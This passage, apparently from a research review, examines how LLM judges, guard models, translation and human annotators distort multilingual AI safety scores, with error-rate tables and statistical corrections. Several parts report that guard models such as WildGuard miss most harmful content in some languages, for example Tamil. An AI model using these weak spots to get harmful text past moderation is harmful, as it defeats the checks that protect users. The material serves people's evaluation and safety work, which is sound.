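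Seah and colleagues also report that a small guard model, Granite Guardian, detected 100% of the Farsi fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information, and they present it as a possible extra safeguard. But the full task set includes many ordinary requests in which the danger comes from a file or website that the agent opens later. If the team tested those prompts too, Granite Guardian was flagging nearly everything, and the result shows a high false-alarm rate instead of good detection.

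### Guard models in Korean, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili

The clearest drop in accuracy comes from a much smaller check. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, were testing a way to make models safer without further training, and needed to know whether they could trust their two judges. One was Qwen3Guard, a guard model. The other was Gemma 3, a general model with instructions written for a guard model. They sampled 50 MultiJail prompts per language and compared the verdicts on the replies with human labels:

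| Language | Qwen3Guard matched humans | Gemma 3 matched humans |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

With 50 replies, the 95% Wilson interval for Qwen3Guard runs from 56% to 81% in Swahili and starts at 93% in Korean. The gap between Swahili and Korean is therefore too large to be chance, while the gap between Swahili and Bengali is borderline.

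However, the annotators read every reply in Korean, so they judged the original text of the Korean replies but GPT-5's translations of the rest. If they disagreed with Qwen3Guard about a Swahili reply, Qwen3Guard might have misclassified it, or GPT-5 might have mistranslated it or turned a garbled reply into a clear one. Either translation problem would lower the measured accuracy in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili but not in Korean, so the real drop in Qwen3Guard's accuracy is probably smaller than 30 points.

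Accuracy does not show whether the judges missed harm or raised false alarms, but the study's main results offer some evidence. For the same Llama model, Qwen3Guard classified 15% of Swahili replies as unsafe, while Gemma 3 classified 56% as unsafe. In Korean, the figures were 36% and 38%.

A judge's measured rate can differ from the true rate by no more than its share of wrong verdicts. Qwen3Guard rated 15% of the Swahili replies harmful, so if it is wrong on 30% of them, the true rate is at most 45%. Gemma 3 rated 56% harmful, so if it is wrong on 36%, the true rate is at least 20%. These figures imply that Qwen3Guard missed more harm than it wrongly flagged and that Gemma 3 did the opposite. That inference is shaky because each accuracy figure comes from only 50 replies, but the 41-point gap between the judges means that at least one of them is off by more than 20 points. Depending on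 which score they saw, a reader could conclude that the model is fairly safe in Swahili or that it fails more often than not.

The drop was more extreme on RabakBench, the Singaporean test set by Chua and colleagues, where WildGuard, a guard model trained on English data, had an F1 score of 78.9% on Singlish and 2.3% on Tamil. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Unless nearly all of WildGuard's Tamil flags were wrong, it caught only about 1% of the harmful Tamil items. If testers used it to grade a chatbot's Tamil replies, almost any chatbot would look safe.

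That result is a reason not to use a guard model outside the languages it was built for, but it is weak evidence about judges with multilingual training. In *IndicSafeEval*, for example, the judge matched human annotators about equally well in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

### Missed hate and false alarms in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) measured both kinds of error for five open moderation systems. It used HateCheck and its multilingual version, test suites that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. About 140 cases per language are hateful statements with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Another 900 or so are harmless but resemble hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to object to it. The guard models received all the hateful cases and at least 418 of the harmless ones in each language.

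These are the results for two guard models in six of the eleven languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: false alarms | Qwen3Guard 8B: missed hate | PolyGuard: false alarms | PolyGuard: missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
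| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

False alarms were common in every language, and for both models the gap between the best and worst language was no larger than chance would produce. Missed hate varied far more. With Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap between English and Hindi was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 points expected by chance. The gap expected by chance is large because the hateful cases in each language come from only about 20 templates.

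These guard models flagged the fewest harmless posts in Hindi because they flagged fewer Hindi posts of any kind, including harmful ones. A study that reported only false alarms would have ranked their performance as best in Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranks hateful cases above harmless ones, regardless of threshold, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In nine of the languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic and Hindi, the score barely changed and stayed below 0.6. Larger guard models may therefore widen the differences between languages, because they improve most in the languages where the small ones already did best.

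The study counts none of its eleven languages as low-resource, so this is not a result about low-resource languages. The guard models did badly on Hindi written in Latin script, which many people use online but which may be rare in the models' training data. A simpler toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the same harmful Hindi cases, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones. The guard models were also being used outside their main task, which is to check requests to a chatbot and its replies.

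All three researchers work for or advise a company that sells the kind of harm-detection systems the paper argues for. They did not test the company's products, and they have released their code and results, so others can check the error rates. The study does not test their broader claim that systems should detect harmful behaviour instead of harmful words.

### One annotator, and disagreements about the rules

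All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct. If an annotator is right a share a of the time, a judge is right a share j of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = a × j + (1 − a) × (1 − j)

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time in both English and another language. If the English annotator is right 95% of the time, the judge and annotator will agree on 86% of replies. If the annotator in the other language is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 74%. The judge would seem 12 points worse in the second language, although only the annotators differ.

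Small human error rates matter most when harmful replies are rare. In the Japanese test, annotators labelled 30 of the second model's 400 replies harmful, and the judge flagged 11 of those 30, a sensitivity of 37%. If the annotators had wrongly labelled 3% of the harmless replies (about 11) as harmful, and the judge had correctly labelled all of these harmless, only 19 replies would have been truly harmful. The judge would have flagged 11 of those 19, a sensitivity of 58%.

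A second annotator would help reveal such errors, but the joint test had only one each for Farsi and Telugu, and apparently only one for Cantonese. Korea's institute used four reviewers. They disagreed often, and the same reviewer sometimes gave a different answer on a second reading. In some cases the judge's output helped a reviewer reconsider. That may have improved the labels, but it also means the labels are not an independent check on the judge.

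Annotators in different countries also judged similar replies differently. When a French and an English reply described the same ways of disabling copyright protection, the French annotator considered the detail usable and therefore harmful, but the English annotator did not. The institutes attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between verdicts in English and other languages to real differences in the replies, so differences between annotators could account for up to 20%.

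The right answer can also depend on local law. The Cantonese test included a request for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether models respect copyright. The annotator worked in Canada and judged replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants there. Copyright in the poem expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

Some of the judge's apparent errors come from unclear rules. The Cantonese annotator found a reply explaining how to make fake videos of a public figure acceptable under the written guidelines because it included a warning. The institutes' overall analysis treats accepting such a reply as a judge error, and the most common one in the test. If the Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines strictly and other annotators followed their own sense of harm, that difference alone could make the judge look more accurate in Cantonese.

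In the agent test, some annotators always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a difficult task "not applicable", which removed it from the calculation. An annotator who leaves out hard cases makes the judge look better in that language. Annotators also disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

Human labels are not always worse in languages with less data. In the hate-speech task that Mustafa and Wu describe, annotators agreed more in Bodo (a kappa of 0.63) than in English (0.37). The Bodo items were easier, but a classifier tested on both would still be scored against noisier labels in English.

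The accuracy of the HateCheck annotators also shows no clear pattern. Averaged over hateful and harmless cases, it is 99% in English, 92% in Hindi, 86% in Arabic and 70% in French. The English figure is inflated because the developers kept only cases on which most annotators agreed with the intended label. In French, annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. Three guard models did about as well as the French annotators or better, but this is stronger evidence that the French cases are contested than that the models are good.

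The clearer difference is that low-resource languages have too few annotators to discover such problems. If two people disagree on half of the replies, researchers can at least see that the labels are unreliable. With only one annotator in Telugu, there is no disagreement to reveal wrong labels, however many there are.

### How often researchers check their judges

Many researchers do not compare their judge with people in every language they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the survey that began with 650 papers, examined how the 33 multilingual or low-resource papers among them checked their judges. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither. Those eight include three of the four papers on safety or toxicity.

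A paper counts among the 23 even if its judge was checked in only one language. One of these papers presents a judge of dialogue quality for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but reports a comparison with human ratings only in English. Researchers probably choose English because human ratings already exist for it, but a judge is also least likely to fail in English.

Three of the eight unchecked papers used LLMs to judge text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on GPT-4o's language coverage. Another used three models to score answers in Yoruba. The third covered 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated the judge's preferences as the correct answers.

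One paper that did check judges in such languages found that LLM judges and people agreed less when they scored answers directly, particularly in the Indian languages Bengali and Odia. Another tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give high scores where people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Both findings concern the general quality of text, so they are weaker evidence about safety verdicts.

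## How the errors combine, and how they can be separated

Testers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in a language can calculate how its mistakes change the score and often correct for them. But the correction makes the score noisier, especially where the judge is weak.

### How a judge can create a gap or hide one

Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests in English and 1,000 in language A, and 100 of its replies in each language are harmful. The English judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 90 of the harmful replies and 27 of the 900 harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 11.7%. The judge in language A has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%. It flags 70 harmful replies and 135 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 20.5%. The measured rate is almost twice as high in language A, although the true rate is 10% in both languages.

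In language B, the model really is twice as unsafe, with 200 harmful replies. The judge has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 100 harmful replies and 16 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 11.6%, slightly below the English rate. Such low sensitivity is realistic, since the judge in the joint test caught only 47% of the harmful Japanese replies that annotators found.

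Errors from different stages can also cancel. Suppose the true rate is 20%, but translation garbles a quarter of the prompts, so only 15% of the replies are harmful. A judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89% would then give a measured rate of 19.9%, close to the true rate. If the testers corrected the judge's errors but not the translation, the measured rate would fall to 15%, further from the true rate.

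### Correcting the score

As set out earlier, the measured rate is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The correction gives (0.205 − 0.15) / 0.55, or 10%, for language A and (0.116 − 0.02) / 0.48, or 20%, for language B.

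The denominator is Youden's J. Dividing by it also magnifies the random error in the measured rate, by a factor of 1.15 for the English judge (1 / 0.87) and 1.82 for the judge in language A (1 / 0.55). This matters most for small test sets. After correction, 300 judge-graded replies are as informative as about 200 perfectly graded ones in English, but only 50 in language A.

This assumes that the testers know the judge's accuracy exactly. In practice they estimate it from replies that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes both parts:

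standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the measured rate on n replies, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The human-labelled sample contains m₁ harmful replies and m₀ harmless ones.

Suppose the judge grades 300 replies in each language, and native speakers who make no mistakes label another 100, of which 10 are harmful. The table gives the estimated rate and its 95% margin in percentage points:

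| Method | English | Language A |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 11.7% ± 3.6 | 20.5% ± 4.6 |
| Corrected, judge's accuracy known exactly | 10% ± 4.2 | 10% ± 8.3 |
| Corrected, judge's accuracy estimated from 100 labels | 10% ± 5.9 | 10% ± 15.5 |
| The 100 human labels alone | 10% ± 5.9 | 10% ± 5.9 |
| Human labels adjusted with the judge's scores | 10% ± 4.2 | 10% ± 5.5 |

The uncorrected scores have the narrowest intervals, but the one for language A excludes the true rate. The corrected score for language A is right on average, but it is so imprecise that the testers would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and counting the harmful replies among the 100 that humans labeled.

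Adding prompts would not narrow the margin in language A below about 13 points, however many replies the judge graded, because 90 harmless replies are too few to measure the judge's specificity precisely. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 690 human labels with the judge, compared with about 140 without it.

The last row of the table uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human-labelled rate instead of the judge's:

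estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 300 replies − judge's rate on the 100 labelled ones)

The testers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is essentially the human rate. This method is safer for a language with an unreliable judge, but the labelled replies must be a random sample of the kind being tested. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if the sample isn't random, for example because the testers added harmful replies to measure sensitivity. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works with such a sample as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

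### Why English figures cannot correct other languages

Human labels are expensive, so a team might measure its judge's accuracy only in English and use the same figures for every language. In the example, correcting with the English figures gives 20.1% for language A and 10% for English, which widens the false gap from 8.8 points to 10.1. The same mistake gives 9.9% for language B, so the real doubling stays hidden.

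*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem with two models instead of two languages. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one set of accuracy figures for both models can turn such a mismatch into a confident result in the wrong direction, which happened in one of the comparisons. The lower J is, the more the correction magnifies the mismatch.

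Fiedler recommends first checking whether J differs between the groups, but that check also requires many labels. With 100 labels per language, the difference in J between English and language A (0.32) would have a margin of error of about 0.35, so a team could easily miss it.

### What an imperfect judge does to a pass mark

Developers and regulators may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the judge's verdicts, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. The paper tries the test on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies. It doesn't compare languages, but it shows how a weak judge would make the test less effective.

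If the limit is 10% harmful replies, the judge would on average flag 11.7% of the English replies from a model exactly at the limit. With 100 human labels and 10,000 replies graded by the judge, the sample sizes in their main simulation, the pass mark has to drop to 8.6% of replies flagged to keep the risk of passing such a model at 5%. A model with a true failure rate below about 6% would usually pass.

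In language A, the limit becomes 20.5% and the pass mark 14.4%. The judge flags 15% of harmless replies, so even a model that never gave a harmful reply would fail more often than not. If the testers knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the pass mark would be 19.8% and safe models would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap", and the remedy is to collect more human labels rather than add more prompts.

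They also derive when using the judge improves on human labels alone. With the same 10% limit and a true failure rate of 5%, even the English judge in this example falls slightly short. Its specificity is 97%, and 98% would be enough. But their method assumes the human labels are correct, and they leave open what to do when people disagree about safety.

### Models that estimate several sources at once

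Correcting the judge leaves the variation from translators, prompts and repeated runs. Statisticians can estimate these together if the test varies them separately. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, treat each grade as a sum of effects:

grade = overall level + grader + model + item + grader-by-item effect

The grader effect is how lenient a person or LLM judge is on average. The grader-by-item effect is whether that grader treats particular items unusually. A further step converts the sum, which is on an underlying scale, into a grade from 1 to 10.

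This method separates two kinds of disagreement that a single agreement figure mixes together. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict. Alpha rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average leniency, so most of the disagreement was a constant shift that a tester could correct. All the data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates the method but contains no evidence about real graders.

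Dubois and colleagues do not include language in their analysis, but adding it would be simple. A grader-by-language effect would show whether a grader is more lenient in Telugu than in English, compared with the other graders. Some of those graders must be people who read Telugu, because if every grader is an LLM and all of them are too lenient in Telugu, the tested model will appear safer in Telugu.

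The same approach shows where more data would help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the variation in benchmark scores between systems, items, judges and runs, and finds that the error from judges that favour particular systems shrinks only with more judges, not more items. The same argument applies to judges that are harsher in particular languages.

Suppose the measured gap between two languages would typically move by 2 points with new prompts, 4 with a different judge and 3 with a different translator. If these errors are independent, the total is

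√(2² + 4² + 3²) = 5.4 points

Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 5.0, while three judges and three translators with the original number of prompts would reduce it to 3.5.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* also uses three runs because a test with only one run cannot measure random noise. With a single run, an odd result for a particular combination of model, prompt and judge could be either an effect that would recur or chance.

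### What the largest multilingual study could separate

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* is the most ambitious attempt to separate the causes on real safety data. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They gave each configuration the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million replies.

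They analysed the results with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In simplified form,

chance of a safe reply = σ( a × [ (model + model-in-language) − (prompt + language + prompt-in-language) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The model term is a model's general safety, and the prompt term is how hard a request is to handle safely in English. The language term raises or lowers the difficulty of every prompt in a language. The model-in-language term is how unusually weak or strong a model is in that language, and the prompt-in-language term is how unusually hard a request is in that language.

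Safety did not consistently decline as training data became scarcer. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful replies most often in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Across all Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies were harmful in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates of harmful replies in Swahili or Javanese.

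Grok's rates could have been lower outside English only because it could not follow the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had another model check for this, and it classified about 2% of Grok's replies in English and the three low-resource languages as failures to understand. Excluding these replies raised the Javanese rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate. The reversal, in which English had the higher rate, also appeared on a second set of prompts, XSafety, but in fewer Grok configurations and in several GPT ones.

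Prompts that were unusually hard in one language exposed translation errors. Native speakers rated all 315 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable faults in 11% of them, although MultiJail's developers had aimed for a pass rate above 97% in their own checks. The Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car asks how to warm one up, and models gave a safe reply to it only 43% of the time. In another Bengali prompt, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine.

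Such errors make a model look less safe, because it answers a milder request than the one in the English test. Garbled prompts have the opposite effect, because they hide harm. The milder translations were also too rare to explain much overall, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how unusually hard a prompt was. But people translated MultiJail, and most of their translations were good, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about tests that use raw machine translation.

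The study also provides a rough comparison of noise across languages. The table shows how far prompts typically departed from their expected difficulty, and how often three judges disagreed about whether a reply was safe:

| Language | Typical departure | Judges disagreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 (reference) | 9.5% | 0.78 |
| Italian | 0.55 | 7.3% | 0.78 |
| Chinese | 0.54 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
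| Vietnamese | 0.65 | 9.1% | 0.73 |
| Korean | 0.78 | 7.6% | 0.80 |
| Arabic | 0.61 | 8.9% | 0.72 |
| Thai | 0.59 | 9.7% | 0.73 |
| Bengali | 0.63 | 11.6% | 0.68 |
| Swahili | 0.60 | 11.0% | 0.72 |
| Javanese | 0.89 | 16.0% | 0.66 |

The three low-resource languages had the most disagreement between judges, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if resources made no difference. But only Javanese had clearly more disagreement than the rest. The difference between Swahili and Thai is within sampling error, and Swahili has the same kappa as Arabic. Prompts also departed most from their expected difficulty in Javanese, followed by Korean, with Swahili in the middle of the ranking. These results suggest extra noise in Javanese more than in low-resource languages generally.

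The analysis's main weakness is that it has no term for the judge, GPT-5.2, which graded the 1.9 million replies. If GPT-5.2 is too harsh on Swahili replies from every model, the error will be included in the estimated difficulty of Swahili. If it is harsh only on some models or prompts, the error will be included in the other terms. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded a sample instead, the harmful rate for one GPT-4o-mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Zhang and colleagues do not report that change by language.

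Their check against human labels used only 30 replies per language, too few to settle the matter. Kappa between GPT-5.2 and the two evaluators averaged 0.75 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where native speakers took part, and 0.91 in the six languages where the study relied on Google Translate. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that people and judges agree more easily on translated replies, in which case the higher figure is too optimistic.

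Separating the language term from the prompt-in-language terms also requires an assumption. If half the prompts become harder in a language, the analyst has to decide whether the language is harder or only those prompts are. Zhang and colleagues set the scale using 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language. In simulations where half of all prompts shifted in the same direction, 60% of the chosen prompts had shifted, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. In simulations closer to their own data, also with half the prompts shifted, 27% of the chosen prompts had shifted.

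Repeating the analysis on separate halves of the data gave similar prompt-in-language terms (a correlation of 0.90), so random variation between replies does not explain them. But a translation error would be just as repeatable, because every run used the same translation.

### An experiment that would answer the question

No study so far has varied every source of error in English and a low-resource language at the same time:

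| | Versions of each prompt | Runs | Judges | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 1 (3 on a sample) | 2, on 30 replies per language |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 6 | none |
| Joint test in ten languages | 1 | mostly 1 | 1 | often 1 per language |
| Proposed experiment | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 per language |

A fully crossed experiment would combine every version of each source of error with every version of the others, so no judge, translator or run would be tied to only one language. It could use 300 requests in English, Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba. Including Spanish would show whether a problem affects only low-resource languages or any language other than English.

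Three translators would independently translate each request. Three English writers would also reword it, so that the effect of wording on English scores can be compared with the effect of translation. Two models would answer every version five times, for 36,000 replies in total, and three judges would grade them all.

Three native speakers per language would then label the same 400 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. Half could come from replies that at least one judge had flagged, so that the sample included enough harmful ones, and the results would be weighted to correct for the uneven selection. The Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba annotators would need to be bilingual, because they would also have to grade 200 English replies to show whether a higher rate of harmful labels in Yoruba, for example, came from stricter annotators or less safe replies.

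For red teaming, ten bilingual testers for each of the three other languages would attack the models in both English and that language. Goals would be randomly assigned to languages so that no tester attempted the same goal twice. Such repeated attempts were a weakness of the 2026 Singapore exercise.

The results would show which sources of noise are larger in which language. If three Yoruba translations of a request led to different outcomes more often than three English wordings, translation would add more noise in Yoruba than rewording does in English. If Yoruba annotators agreed with each other as well as English annotators did, but the judges agreed less well in Yoruba than in English, the judges would be the source of the extra noise in grading. If ten runs of an identical Yoruba prompt varied no more than ten runs of an English prompt with the same failure rate, the model would be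 equally stable in both languages. Five runs would give a rougher answer.

Three translators are enough to measure how much wording matters for individual requests, but too few to show how much translators differ in overall style. Twelve translators who each handled 75 requests would also produce 900 versions per language and give a much better estimate of those style differences. The design would no longer be fully crossed, but statistical models like the one from Dubois and colleagues can handle that.

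A government institute could afford the labour. The work would take about 550 hours, assuming three minutes per translation or rewording, two minutes per label, 15 minutes per red-teaming conversation and 20 conversations per tester. At the $19 to $54 an hour that RTP-LX paid its translators, that is roughly $10,000 to $30,000, before recruitment, training and management. The 36,000 model replies are about 2% as many as Zhang and colleagues collected. Finding enough qualified Yoruba speakers willing to read harmful text would probably be harder than paying them.

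### What institutes and companies recommend

Current recommendations cover parts of this design, such as the government institutes' calls for repeated runs in every language and human oversight of judges.

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends validating LLM judges separately in each language and cultural context and having native speakers carry out the test attacks on models. It also recommends reporting results by language, type of harm, attack method and disagreement between raters instead of publishing one overall score.

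The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A product may have filters that block harmful requests or replies, so a failure in Swahili could come from the model, the filters or both. Separating these causes would require adding a further comparison to the experiment above.

Because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get full testing, others would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and targeted research. Jailbreak tests would cover more languages, since attackers can use a language that few ordinary users need.

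These recommendations would make scores more trustworthy, but the brief gives no sample sizes or costs. "Validated" could mean anything from 30 labels to several hundred, and the example of language A shows how much that difference matters. The recommendations also don't include equally thorough checks in English, which researchers would need before they could say that noise is worse in other languages.

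Weapons-related tests cannot easily use a dozen translators, because the prompts may contain dangerous details that each extra translator or translation service could leak. Export controls may also restrict who can read the prompts. Researchers would therefore have to measure most sources of noise on less sensitive requests and assume that the results carry over. That is a large assumption for technical prompts, where one wrong term can change the meaning.

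### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues also present the case against large tests. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt, so bigger datasets would exclude many academic researchers. Small datasets let people try ideas quickly, and 50 prompts were enough to show that attacks tailored to each model succeed very often. As a compromise, they suggest using a small, fixed set of prompts for development and the full set for headline results. For a new attack or defence, they suggest checking about 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand.

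A small test is enough to detect a large effect. Fifty prompts and a few hours of a native speaker's time would have revealed the gap between Yoruba and English in Claude Haiku 4.5. The same test would be too small to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 15% one.

A small pilot can also show where to spend more money. With 50 requests, two translators, two judges and two native speakers, researchers could find that one judge flags many harmless replies, or that the two translations of a request often lead to different outcomes. They could then pay for human labels or more translators instead of adding prompts.

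Replacing a full test with a small, carefully selected set of questions is riskier across languages. Beyer and colleagues cite research in which 100 such questions closely predicted scores on a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000. But a set selected from English results may not work as well in Javanese, where Zhang and colleagues found that the difficulty of individual prompts differed most from what the English results predicted.
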